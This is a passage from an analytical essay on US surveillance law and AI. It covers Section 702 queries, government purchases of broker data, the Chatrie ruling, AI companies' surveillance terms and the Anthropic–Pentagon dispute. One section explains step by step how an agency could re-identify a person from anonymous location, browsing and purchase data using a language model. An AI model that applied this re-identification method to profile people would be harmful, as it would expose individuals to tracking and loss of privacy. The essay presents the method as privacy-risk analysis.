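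Few people feel that a spam filter has spied on them, even though it processes every message in their inbox. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues similarly that, under Section 702, the threshold question for an automated step should be whether a human can observe it. On that view, an index containing Dana's emails raises few problems until an analyst sees something from it, which gives courts a definite event to regulate.

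The security expert Bruce Schneier answered this kind of argument in a 2014 essay by comparing computers with dogs. People don't mind undressing in front of a dog because it won't understand what it sees or tell anyone, but a computer can store what it takes in, and other people can act on it. The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White offered a legal reply in a 2011 book on artificial agents. The law already treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job, and they argued that it could treat software acting for an organization the same way. Under that rule, an agency could not avoid responsibility for what its system had learned about Dana by pointing out that no employee had read her mail.

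Posner's argument also fits the software of 2005 better than today's. He described computers that looked for names, addresses and phone numbers and passed the matches to people. A language model can read Dana's emails and write a page about her business, her debts and her opinion of Selim. An analyst who reads that page learns what was in the emails without opening them. A rule based on human observation would therefore have to cover summaries and scores as well as the original messages.

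With that change, the two sides agree about most cases. They still disagree about messages that the model reads and never mentions. Posner's side can fairly point out that nobody has learned anything from those. The best reply is that the model's silence was also a decision about Dana. If the model ranks her twelfth of 50,000 people, an analyst opens her messages because of what the machine read. If it ranks her last, she is left alone for the same reason. (European courts give more weight to the machine stage itself.)

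The NSA has a human analyst review Section 702 information before sending it out, and the FISC requires the government to report promptly if that practice stops. The review should catch some of a model's errors, but the analyst sees only what the model has selected.

### Do searches for Americans need a warrant?

Courts disagree about whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant before an agent searches collected messages for Dana. The leading case concerns Agron Hasbajrami, an Albanian citizen and lawful permanent resident who lived in Brooklyn. The FBI arrested him at Kennedy Airport in 2011 as he was leaving to join a militant group in Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty. The government later revealed that it had used evidence from Section 702 surveillance, and he challenged that evidence.

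In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the incidental collection of his messages. It reasoned, in a passage PCLOB quotes, that communications between terrorists abroad and people in the United States are at least as important to monitor as those among terrorists abroad. But the court treated searching the stored messages as a separate Fourth Amendment event that had to be reasonable on its own. It sent the case back to the trial court to find out what searches the government had run.

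The trial judge, LaShann DeArcy Hall, ruled in December 2024 that the searches for Hasbajrami's messages had violated the Fourth Amendment because the agents had no warrant. She still let prosecutors keep the evidence because she found that the agents had acted in good faith.

The FISC takes a different view. Under a foreign intelligence exception to the warrant requirement, it allows collection without individual warrants if the program is reasonable. It judges searches as part of the whole program, weighing the intrusion on Americans against the government's interest in the intelligence, and doesn't require each U.S. person query to qualify for an exception separately. The court explained this approach again in February 2025, two months after DeArcy Hall's ruling, and relied on it in March. Her decision doesn't bind the FISC, so the agencies can keep searching under the rules the FISC approves.

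Defenders of warrantless searches argue that the government has already obtained the messages lawfully. Police don't need a warrant to reread a case file or to compare a new fingerprint with those on record. A search for Dana collects nothing new, and only helps an agent find messages the agent was already allowed to read. A warrant would also require probable cause, which the FBI may not have early in an investigation and would rarely have against a victim, who hasn't done anything wrong. PCLOB reports that U.S. person queries have helped stop threats to human life and critical infrastructure since 2023. Klein (2026), a former chairman of the board, told a Senate committee that the government had used Section 702 lawfully for nearly 20 years "with incalculable benefit" to security.

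Critics reply that the government could collect the messages without a warrant only because it wasn't trying to get Dana's. The Brennan Center's brief *FISA Section 702* argues that deliberately searching for her afterwards is a way around the Fourth Amendment. The critics can also cite *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully seize a phone during an arrest generally need a warrant to search it. A phone full of messages resembles the government's collected messages much more closely than a fingerprint does.

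The critics have the better analogy, but the defenders are right that requiring warrants for searches about victims could delay a warning to a company under attack. This supports an exception for victims, but it does much less to justify warrantless searches about suspects.

The claim that agents were already allowed to read the messages is more worrying when AI can read them at low cost. For most of Section 702's history, agents could legally read a target's whole file, but few had the time, so they had little practical access to information about the Americans in it. In *Jones*, Justice Alito called this kind of privacy protection practical rather than legal. If a model can read every file, the agency can actually read everything it is allowed to, and it needs fewer searches for Americans to learn about them.

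The New York approach might not cover an instruction to read everything, because it regulates each search and such an instruction may not include one. The FISC's approach looks less protective, but it could cover that instruction because the court considers how intrusive the whole program is. The court rejected the first drug certification partly on those grounds, and it could treat a model that reads everyone's messages the same way. But it would have to know about the model, and FBI staff had been using the participants filter for about ten years before the Justice Department raised it.

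## Bought and public data about people at home

The rules on searching for Dana's messages apply only to what the agencies collected under Section 702. An agency can also buy records of where her phone has been, which websites she visited and what she bought. It can read her public posts, look her up in property and court records, and watch cameras in public places. The agencies read the law as requiring no certification, foreign target or court order for any of this. McKenna (2023), in *Why US agencies buy personal info*, noted that the law restricts how the government gathers information about citizens but mostly doesn't address buying it.

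### From a phone app to an agency

Suppose Dana installs a weather app and lets it use her location for the local forecast. The app's developer sells her location records to a data broker, a company that collects and resells personal information. The broker sells them to a defense contractor, which sells them to an agency. Senator Wyden (2024) traced this chain in a letter to the Director of National Intelligence. The records contain times, coordinates and an advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognize the same phone in different apps. They usually don't include Dana's name.

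Online advertising is a more direct source of location data. When an app has space for an ad, it can send the phone's identifier and location to many companies that bid for the space, and the losing bidders can keep the data. Cox (2026), in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, reported on an internal document showing that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had used location data from the advertising industry to track phones.

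Some of these sales may be illegal. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against X-Mode Social, a broker whose data reached US military customers through contractors. The commission argued that companies can't lawfully sell such sensitive data without informed consent. According to Wyden, people must also agree to the sale of their data to "government contractors for national security purposes". After seven years of investigating brokers, he knew of no company that warned people about such sales. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted 8–1 to back the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, according to a Techdirt post. Neither case penalizes an agency for buying the data.

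### What the agencies have bought

In January 2022, a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence completed a report on commercially available information. The report became public in 2023. The panel observed that no government could have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had much the same effect. It recommended that the agencies catalog the information they buy, which suggests that nobody had a full list.

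The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which collects military intelligence for the Pentagon, described its use of phone location data in unusual detail in a January 2021 memo to Wyden. It paid another agency to buy the data in bulk. The supplier didn't separate American from foreign data, so the DIA put the US locations in a separate database. According to Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021), analysts needed approval from the agency's leadership, lawyers and oversight body to search that database, and had received it five times in two and a half years.

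The DIA granted only five permissions, which suggests that the approval process restrained analysts. But the memo, which Common Dreams (2021) quoted, didn't give the number of searches under each permission or the number of phones involved. *Claude and the Constitution*, Just Security's list of questions for Congress about Section 702 and AI, urges members to ask how many permissions the DIA has granted since.

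Other purchases covered far more people. Patel describes reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing history and the contents of their communications. The NSA bought Americans' internet metadata. Wyden spent nearly three years seeking permission to say so publicly, and got it only after he placed a hold on the nomination of the agency's next director.

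Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reported in March that the FBI was still buying location data. Cox found that ICE had bought access to tools similar to CBP's. In July a leaked list of ICE's tools, summarized on Techdirt's *locate x* page, included smartphone location data and facial recognition apps, but it did not show how often officers use them.

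The intelligence agencies have begun to publish more about the data they buy. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) describes ODNI's first report on commercial data, from September 2026, which gives statistics on purchases of sensitive data and some of the spending. Sherman wants Congress to require the same of federal law enforcement, which discloses less.

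### Records that someone else holds

The agencies' legal position starts from the third-party doctrine, the courts' rule on information that people share with companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his checks and deposit slips, because he had given them to the bank voluntarily and had taken the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

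The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally prohibits phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process. But it lets them give many of those records to private parties, who can sell them to the government. The Consumer Federation of America and its allies call this the data broker loophole.

The Supreme Court made an exception to the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter* (2018). Police had obtained records of the cell towers that a robbery suspect's phone connected to, and the Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than checks do, and that people don't really choose to share them because they can hardly take part in modern life without a phone. It didn't decide whether police could get less than seven days of records without a warrant.

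### When harmless facts add up

One trip to a pharmacy reveals almost nothing about Dana, but a month of trips can show where she sleeps, which church she attends and whether she is seeing a cancer specialist. According to the aggregation argument, also called the mosaic theory, putting together facts that the government could lawfully have learned one at a time can therefore count as a search. Justice Sotomayor made a version of this argument in *Jones*, writing that GPS records can reveal a person's political, religious and sexual associations.

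Critics ask where the line would be. If collecting an hour of data isn't a search but collecting a month of it is, an officer can't tell when the search begins. It also seems odd that several lawful acts could add up to an unlawful one. An officer may follow Dana down the street, read her public posts and look up who owns her house, and combining such facts is ordinary detective work.

Supporters can answer with Alito's point that cost limited detectives to profiling a few people this way. That is a good reason to treat AI-assisted profiling differently from detective work, but officers still wouldn't know at what point adding another fact to a profile goes too far.

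Public cameras are the hardest case, because people generally have no expectation of privacy on a street. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned in a court filing quoted in Just Security that AI could turn millions of camera feeds into "real-time, population-scale tracking". The government may own many of the cameras, so it might not need to buy the footage or compel anyone to hand it over.

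### The geofence case

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) settled some of these questions for phone location data. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, police got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were near a place at a given time. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 devices that had been within 150 meters during the hour around the robbery. The police asked for more data on all 19, and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. Google then supplied two hours of movements for those nine, including places outside the 150 meters, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

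On June 29, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected the expectation-of-privacy test. Google's records could place a phone within about 20 meters and logged a location about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. The government argued that two hours of data reveals little about anyone. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private, and that Fourth Amendment protection doesn't begin only once an intrusion "goes too far". She also rejected the third-party argument, writing that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

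This rule protects phone location history for any length of time, which avoids the problem of where to draw the line. Kagan raised that problem against the government when she asked whether police limited to six hours of data could take six hours, wait 30 minutes and take six more. But the rule covers only one kind of record, so it doesn't clearly protect Dana from a profile that an agency builds from her shopping, public posts and the county's property records.

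Gorsuch complained that the majority hadn't explained why tracking a phone for an hour or two is a search when an officer could follow Chatrie for just as long. Kagan relied on Alito's reasoning about cost, but Alito dissented. CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers 'major win' for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling* (2026) reported that dissenting justices expected "seismic" effects on Fourth Amendment law.

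The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The Court's decision will have less effect on Google, which in July 2025 moved this location data onto users' phones and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it. Brokers can still sell the location data that other apps collect.

### Does the ruling cover a purchase?

According to Patel, the agencies hold that *Carpenter* requires a warrant when the government compels a company to produce records, but not when it buys them. *Chatrie* didn't decide this, and both sides can quote it. Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", and a buyer doesn't demand anything. But she also denied that using a phone means sharing information that companies can then pass freely to the government, which is roughly what brokers do.

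Much may depend on consent. Tech Policy Press argues that courts should now ask whether a user meant to give a company the information or only to have the company keep it for them. Dana gave the weather app her location to get a forecast, so she has a good claim that she never meant to share it more widely. The government would reply that she accepted terms allowing the developer to sell it. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves important questions for lower courts, and this is one of them.

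In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch repeats an analogy by Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. It compares police buying data without a warrant to police paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a tenant's spare key and walking in. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because a lease doesn't let the landlord sell entry, while an app's terms may allow the sale of data. Still, Kagan gave little weight to the prompts that led people to turn on Google's tracking, since they didn't mention how precise it was or that the government might get the results. A court that treated a weather app's terms the same way would probably side with Dana.

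In its memo, the DIA had also argued that *Carpenter* protects only location data about specific individuals, so it doesn't cover bulk purchases. That is much harder to defend now, because the police in *Chatrie* had no suspect and began with everyone near a building. The memo's other point, that *Carpenter* expressly didn't consider national security, still stands because *Chatrie* was about a robbery. Lopez (2026) warns in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* that without legislation the ruling could be a high-water mark for digital privacy.

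### Finding Dana in files without names

Suppose an agency has bought 30 days of location data on a million phones in Ohio, along with browsing and purchase records. None of the files contains a name. The next table shows how the agency could connect the files to Dana.

| Data | Source | What connects it to Dana | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone locations | Broker | The places the phone goes | Nights at one house, weekdays at a valve company, Thursdays at an office building |
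| Property records and the company's website | Public | Her address and employer | Her name, job title and work email |
| Browsing records | Broker | The phone's advertising identifier | Pages about bankruptcy and Turkish customs forms |
| Purchases | Broker | A scrambled version of her email address | Three flights to Istanbul |
| Posts on a town forum under a false name | Public | What she writes about and how she writes | Complaints about the mayor and plans for a protest |

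Three phones spend their nights at the house and 40 spend their weekdays at the valve company, but only one does both. Property records show that Dana owns the house, and the company's website lists her as its sales manager. If the other two phones in the house had no connection to the company, the chance that either would be among the 40 by coincidence would be about 1 in 12,500 (two phones times 40 in a million). This estimate would not apply if she had a husband who also worked there.

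Purchase files often replace an email address with a code computed from it. The same method always produces the same code for the same address, so the agency can use ordinary software to compute the code for the address on the company's website and look for it in the file.

A language model can add the forum posts to Dana's file, even though they share no identifier with the other records, by comparing what the anonymous writer mentions with what the agency already knows about Dana. The Hacker News experiments matched accounts to LinkedIn profiles in a similar way. The model can then read the whole file and write that Dana has money trouble, travels to Turkey, consults a lawyer on Thursdays and is organizing against the mayor.

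Some of this might be wrong. The office building may also contain a dentist, and Dana may have read about bankruptcy because a customer owes her company money.

If software first reduces the location data to a list of places, the whole file might come to 50,000 tokens, which would cost five cents to read at $1 per million tokens. Reading a file on each of Ohio's roughly 12 million people would cost about $600,000, plus the price of the data. During the Vietnam War, according to Patel, the Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and antiwar groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. A model could read 100,000 files like Dana's for $5,000.

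An analyst at the agency could also start without Dana's name and ask the model who in the data is likely to attend a protest against ICE. The model could produce a list of names.

The targeted-collection rule doesn't limit any of this, because the agency had Dana's records before anyone chose her as a target. It used no selector to get them, so nobody reviewed a targeting decision. If critics accuse the agency of mass surveillance, it can say that its analyst looked up one person.

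The foreign requirement does not protect Dana any better. Section 702 forbids the government to target her, but only in surveillance under that section. Her business with Selim might even give the agency a foreign intelligence reason to look at her under Executive Order 12333. The DIA did apply a version of the foreign requirement when it put US locations in a separate database, but that was its own procedure, not one required by a warrant or court order.

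There is some evidence that the Pentagon is interested in combining AI with bought data. The Spokesman-Review, citing *The New York Times*, reported that Anthropic refused a Pentagon request to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans. The privacy group EPIC quotes the *Times* as giving "geolocation and web browsing data" as examples. The request doesn't show that the Pentagon has built profiles like Dana's.

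### The agencies' case for buying

The agencies argue they already have privacy rules for purchased data. ODNI's 2024 framework calls for sensitive data to get extra protections, such as limits on access, written justifications and the deletion of information about Americans. A dataset can qualify as sensitive if it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a "de minimis" (trivial) volume of data that reveals their patterns of life. Patel objects that each agency decides what these words mean and which protections to apply, and that the framework doesn't list location data as sensitive.

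AI Analytics' *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* describes a later policy that replaced the framework and requires assessments, approvals and reports. These requirements are worth having, and ODNI's September report is better than the earlier secrecy, but agencies may not follow their own rules. According to POGO, a government watchdog group, the DHS inspector general found systemic failures to follow internal policies on buying technology.

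The rules on AI are also vague. In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security with one that requires AI use to respect civil liberties but, according to Patel, doesn't explain how. But Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the department has sufficient policy on AI and autonomous weapons, and attributed its dispute with Anthropic mostly to personalities and politics.

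Another argument is that the data is useful. The 2022 panel concluded that the data "clearly provides intelligence value" whether people or machines review it, according to The Verge Today. Purchased shipping records could help an analyst understand Selim's business without reading anyone's mail. The argument is weaker for data about people in Ohio. The DIA could already separate US locations from foreign ones, so it could have deleted the US ones instead of keeping them to search later.

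The agencies can also point out that advertisers, investors and foreign intelligence services can buy Dana's location, so a ban on federal purchases would stop her own government from buying it but not these other buyers. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted similar reasoning. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), it let police look into a backyard from a plane without a warrant because anyone flying over could have seen the same thing.

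But an advertiser can't arrest Dana, deny her a security clearance or search for her in Section 702 data. The fact that a hostile government can buy her location is a much better reason to stop companies from selling it than to let more agencies buy it.

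## What AI companies' rules allow

Federal law does little to stop an agency from buying location records on a million people in Ohio and having a language model read them, but the company that makes the model can forbid this in its terms. AI companies set those terms in a general usage policy and in contracts with particular customers, which can replace parts of the policy. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies can negotiate such contracts, so the rules that apply to them can differ a good deal from the public ones.

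### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gives foreigners the same protection as Americans. Customers may not track anyone without consent by monitoring their movements, online activity, communications or associations. The ban covers both live monitoring and "analysis of previously collected data". Customers also may not unmask anonymous accounts or compile dossiers to surveil people, although the policy permits aggregated or anonymized analysis. An ordinary customer therefore couldn't use Claude to look for smuggling in Selim's mail or to combine Dana's location records with her forum posts.

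Anthropic may loosen its restrictions to suit a government agency's mission and legal powers if it thinks the remaining safeguards are adequate. Its help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of letting selected agencies use Claude for "foreign intelligence analysis in accordance with applicable law". The bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, weapons design and disinformation still apply to these agencies. Before agreeing to an exception, Anthropic also considers how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has. It has limited these exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in its safety policy that excludes its most dangerous models.

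Anthropic's Pentagon contract had a narrower ban. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, the company loosened its national security terms but kept prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and "mass surveillance of Americans". Monitoring one American is domestic surveillance, but not obviously mass surveillance.

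### The Pentagon dispute

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. After the raid that captured Maduro that month, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, whose platform ran Claude, whether the military had used the model. Scientific American reported that the question alarmed the Pentagon, although Anthropic disputed that the question was a criticism of the operation. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the "any lawful use" language.

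Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", but considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that, to the extent such surveillance was legal, the law had not caught up with AI. He gave the example of the government buying records of Americans' movements and browsing, which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

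On February 27 Hegseth publicly directed the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. In an April order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a federal appeals court said Anthropic's refusal to authorize mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare had prompted the decision.

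Hegseth had relied on two laws that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in late March while the case went on. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military gets AI during a war.

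The final rulings split the same way. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation based on an "empty invocation of national security". EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that she left open whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech.

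On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic, the majority answered that to manipulate can simply mean to control, so it considered Anthropic's actions regardless of motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

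Anthropic won under one law and lost under the other, and the loss was enough to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending as of late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

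### What the other companies signed

Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for its Grok model on classified systems before Anthropic refused, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms by May.

OpenAI has published parts of two versions of its contract. The first, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), let the department use the models for all lawful purposes. Intelligence work had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and directives requiring a foreign intelligence purpose. The contract also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". This ban is very weak because an agency that follows any rules at all can say its monitoring is constrained.

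After criticism, OpenAI and the department added stronger language on March 2. The system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of U.S. persons or nationals. The department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a message quoted by Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

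OpenAI says the contract holds the department to surveillance law as it stood at signing, even if Congress or the Pentagon later loosens it. The published text supports this better for weapons than for surveillance, because it cites the weapons directive by date but lists the surveillance laws without dates and refers to "applicable" directives.

Google hasn't published its contract with the Pentagon. Reuters, citing a report in The Information that Reuters couldn't verify, quoted a clause saying the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance" without "appropriate human oversight and control". Google reportedly can't veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. A Pentagon official confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the agreement includes "lawful use" language.

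### Four test cases

The differences between these clauses are easier to see when all of them have to handle the same requests. Suppose a government customer wants a model to do four things:

- **Foreign targets:** summarize the messages of 300,000 Section 702 targets.
- **American contacts:** profile the Americans who write to those targets.
- **A city:** build a file on each of a million residents from bought data.
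- **An activist:** monitor Ruth, an American who organizes protests in Ohio.

At $1 per million tokens, cost would not prevent any of this. Even rereading a file like Dana's every day for a year to keep watch on Ruth would cost about $18.

The table shows whether each set of terms permits the work, and the words that decide it.

| Terms | Foreign targets | American contacts | A city | An activist |
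| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, public policy | No: "a person" | No: "associations" | No: "previously collected data" | No: "a person" |
| Anthropic, exceptions page | Yes: "foreign intelligence" | Unclear: "analysis" | No: "domestic" | No: "domestic" |
| Anthropic, Pentagon contract | Yes: "Americans" | Unclear: "surveillance" | No: "mass" | Probably: "mass" |
| OpenAI, February 28 | Yes: "U.S. persons" | Probably: "unconstrained" | Probably: "unconstrained" | Only with a "foreign intelligence purpose" |
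| OpenAI, March 2 | Yes, but not for the NSA | Unclear: "deliberate" | Probably not: "use of commercially acquired" | No: "intentionally" |
| Google, as reported | Yes: "domestic" | Probably: "mass" | With "human oversight" | Probably: "mass" |
| xAI | If lawful | If lawful | If lawful | If lawful |

Every government contract permits the work on foreign targets, and none sets a maximum number. An agency could go from 300,000 people to three million without asking the company for new terms. OpenAI's March wording excludes the agency that does Section 702 targeting, but that only limits who the customer is. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) asks whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the Pentagon run its tasks.

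The contacts are harder to classify. If each of the 300,000 targets wrote to 50 different people and 1 percent of those were Americans, the model would profile 150,000 Americans. Most people would call that mass surveillance, but Laperruque explains that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching or analyzing data it already has. Under that definition, neither Anthropic's contract nor the first half of OpenAI's March addition covers the profiles.

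OpenAI's addition also bans "tracking" and "monitoring", which are broader terms, but only when the activity is deliberate. A request to profile Selim's American contacts is plainly deliberate. A request to describe everyone Selim deals with could produce the same page about Dana, but the customer could call her inclusion incidental. The wording of the prompt would then decide whether the ban applies, as wording can decide the outcome under the Section 702 query rules.

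Amodei's statement was about the city example, which any sensible reading of "mass" covers. OpenAI's March wording should cover the city too, because the wording mentions using bought data as well as buying it. The word "deliberate" is again the weak point, because a military unit might say that it was looking for foreign agents in the city and that its files on residents were a by-product. Laperruque makes the same point about the prayer app data that the military bought, noting that if just 1 percent of the app's users were Americans, the military got records on nearly a million of them without targeting any.

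Whether Google's reported clause permits the city's files may depend on how much human oversight counts as "appropriate". If it is enough for an officer to approve the project and read the top 1 percent of results, the clause permits them.

Ruth gets the least protection from the word "mass". Anthropic's position in the dispute, which many people saw as the stricter one, doesn't clearly cover her. OpenAI's March wording does, because deliberately monitoring even one U.S. person breaks it. But the ban begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it prohibits only what the law already prohibits. OpenAI's February version would have allowed the monitoring if the agency had a foreign intelligence purpose. Just Security suggests that Congress ask whether collecting information on "antifa" counts as such a purpose.

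Cheap analysis makes the word "mass" an even worse way to separate allowed surveillance from prohibited surveillance. An agency could monitor 50,000 activists by giving the model one name at a time, with a separate reason for each. Each request would look targeted, even though together they would amount to mass surveillance. A clause that uses the word needs a numerical threshold, or at least a rule that counts separate requests together.

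### Should the rules cover analysis?

In March, the day after Anthropic sued, Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supported the lawsuit but argued that the company's line on surveillance was unclear. "Mass surveillance" isn't a category in American law, and in its ordinary sense it covers both lawful and illegal practices. The Pentagon can lawfully film everyone who walks up to its doors and compare their faces with those of known terrorists, but intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without warrants would be flagrantly illegal.

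Wittes considers two ways to borrow a definition from the law. Anthropic could ban unlawful surveillance, but that would add nothing because the Pentagon had already asked only for lawful uses. Or it could permit only surveillance that Congress has specifically authorized. Claude could then work on collection under Section 702, which Wittes regards as targeted despite its vast scale, but not under Executive Order 12333. He rejects this option too, because FISA mostly covers communications, not satellite images, purchase records, cameras or a giant DNA database.

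He proposes that the ban cover acquiring data but not analyzing it, because he thinks Anthropic's goal should be to keep Claude from spying on Americans, not to regulate how the government handles data it lawfully has. He would limit the ban to covert acquisition, so that it doesn't apply to openly run programs such as disease tracking. He would also extend it beyond communications to any covert bulk collection of data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process, even when that collection is legal.

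The third part of Wittes's proposal would improve Anthropic's terms, and the proposal would matter when AI does the collecting. If Claude could break into a foreign bank's network and copy the records of a million American customers, Wittes's rule would forbid it to do so. That task takes skill, so the ban would deprive the agency of something useful.

The rule restricts much less in the four test cases. It permits the summaries of foreign targets, the profiles of their American contacts and the monitoring of Ruth, provided that the agency already has the data. For the city, Claude could not help with a covert purchase, but a contracting officer can buy the records without any AI. The rule would then let Claude read all the files, which is the step that a language model makes easy.

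Wittes has good reasons to be wary of restrictions on analysis. His examples are vaccination records and a dataset showing where Americans live in an area the military is considering bombing. A ban on analyzing any large dataset about Americans would stop people from using Claude for public health, and might get civilians killed.

But a rule can separate those uses by what the model produces. Counting the Americans near a target doesn't require a file on each of them. Anthropic's public policy already restricts analysis used to track a person and permits aggregated or anonymized analysis. Wittes suggests that open collection for purposes other than intelligence, law enforcement or defense should presumptively fall outside the ban, and the same test could apply to analysis. A contract could bar an agency from using a model to produce profiles of identifiable Americans for those three purposes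 unless it had a warrant or a specific legal basis for each person.

That rule would need exceptions for some legitimate work, such as finding Americans whom a foreign hacker has attacked. It would still fit the problem better than a rule about acquisition, because it covers the contacts, the city and Ruth without using the word "mass".

### Should a company have a veto?

The Pentagon's best argument is that the government should decide how the military uses AI. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president, but they can't remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A company that can refuse to help with lawful surveillance could later refuse, for worse reasons, to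 help in a war.

The department also has a practical worry. A senior official told Axios that the restrictions left a considerable gray area and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. The four test cases support part of this complaint, because if lawyers can disagree about whether profiling the contacts is mass surveillance, an officer can't be expected to know in the middle of an operation.

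The Pentagon's third argument is weaker. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If so, a clause banning it would have restricted the department very little. Days later, the department accepted additional surveillance language from OpenAI, which weakens a reply it could make, that any clause beyond the law lets the company decide what the clause means. It may have accepted OpenAI's version because that version refers to existing law, so the government can more easily read it as adding nothing.

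None of these arguments justifies the designation. The government can decline to buy a product whose terms it dislikes, and Wittes thinks it should have stopped there. The argument about dependence is also weaker now that Anthropic's competitors have signed, because the Pentagon can get comparable models elsewhere.

The same competition limits how much a veto protects anyone. If Anthropic keeps Claude from reading Dana's location records, the agency can give them to Grok. One company's refusal costs the agency whatever it takes to change suppliers. EFF supported Anthropic in court but still objects to a system in which a few people at the military and an AI company decide Americans' privacy in closed negotiations. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a well-intentioned company should be writing these rules alone. Both are right, but a contract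 is better than nothing until Congress writes the rules.

### People outside the United States

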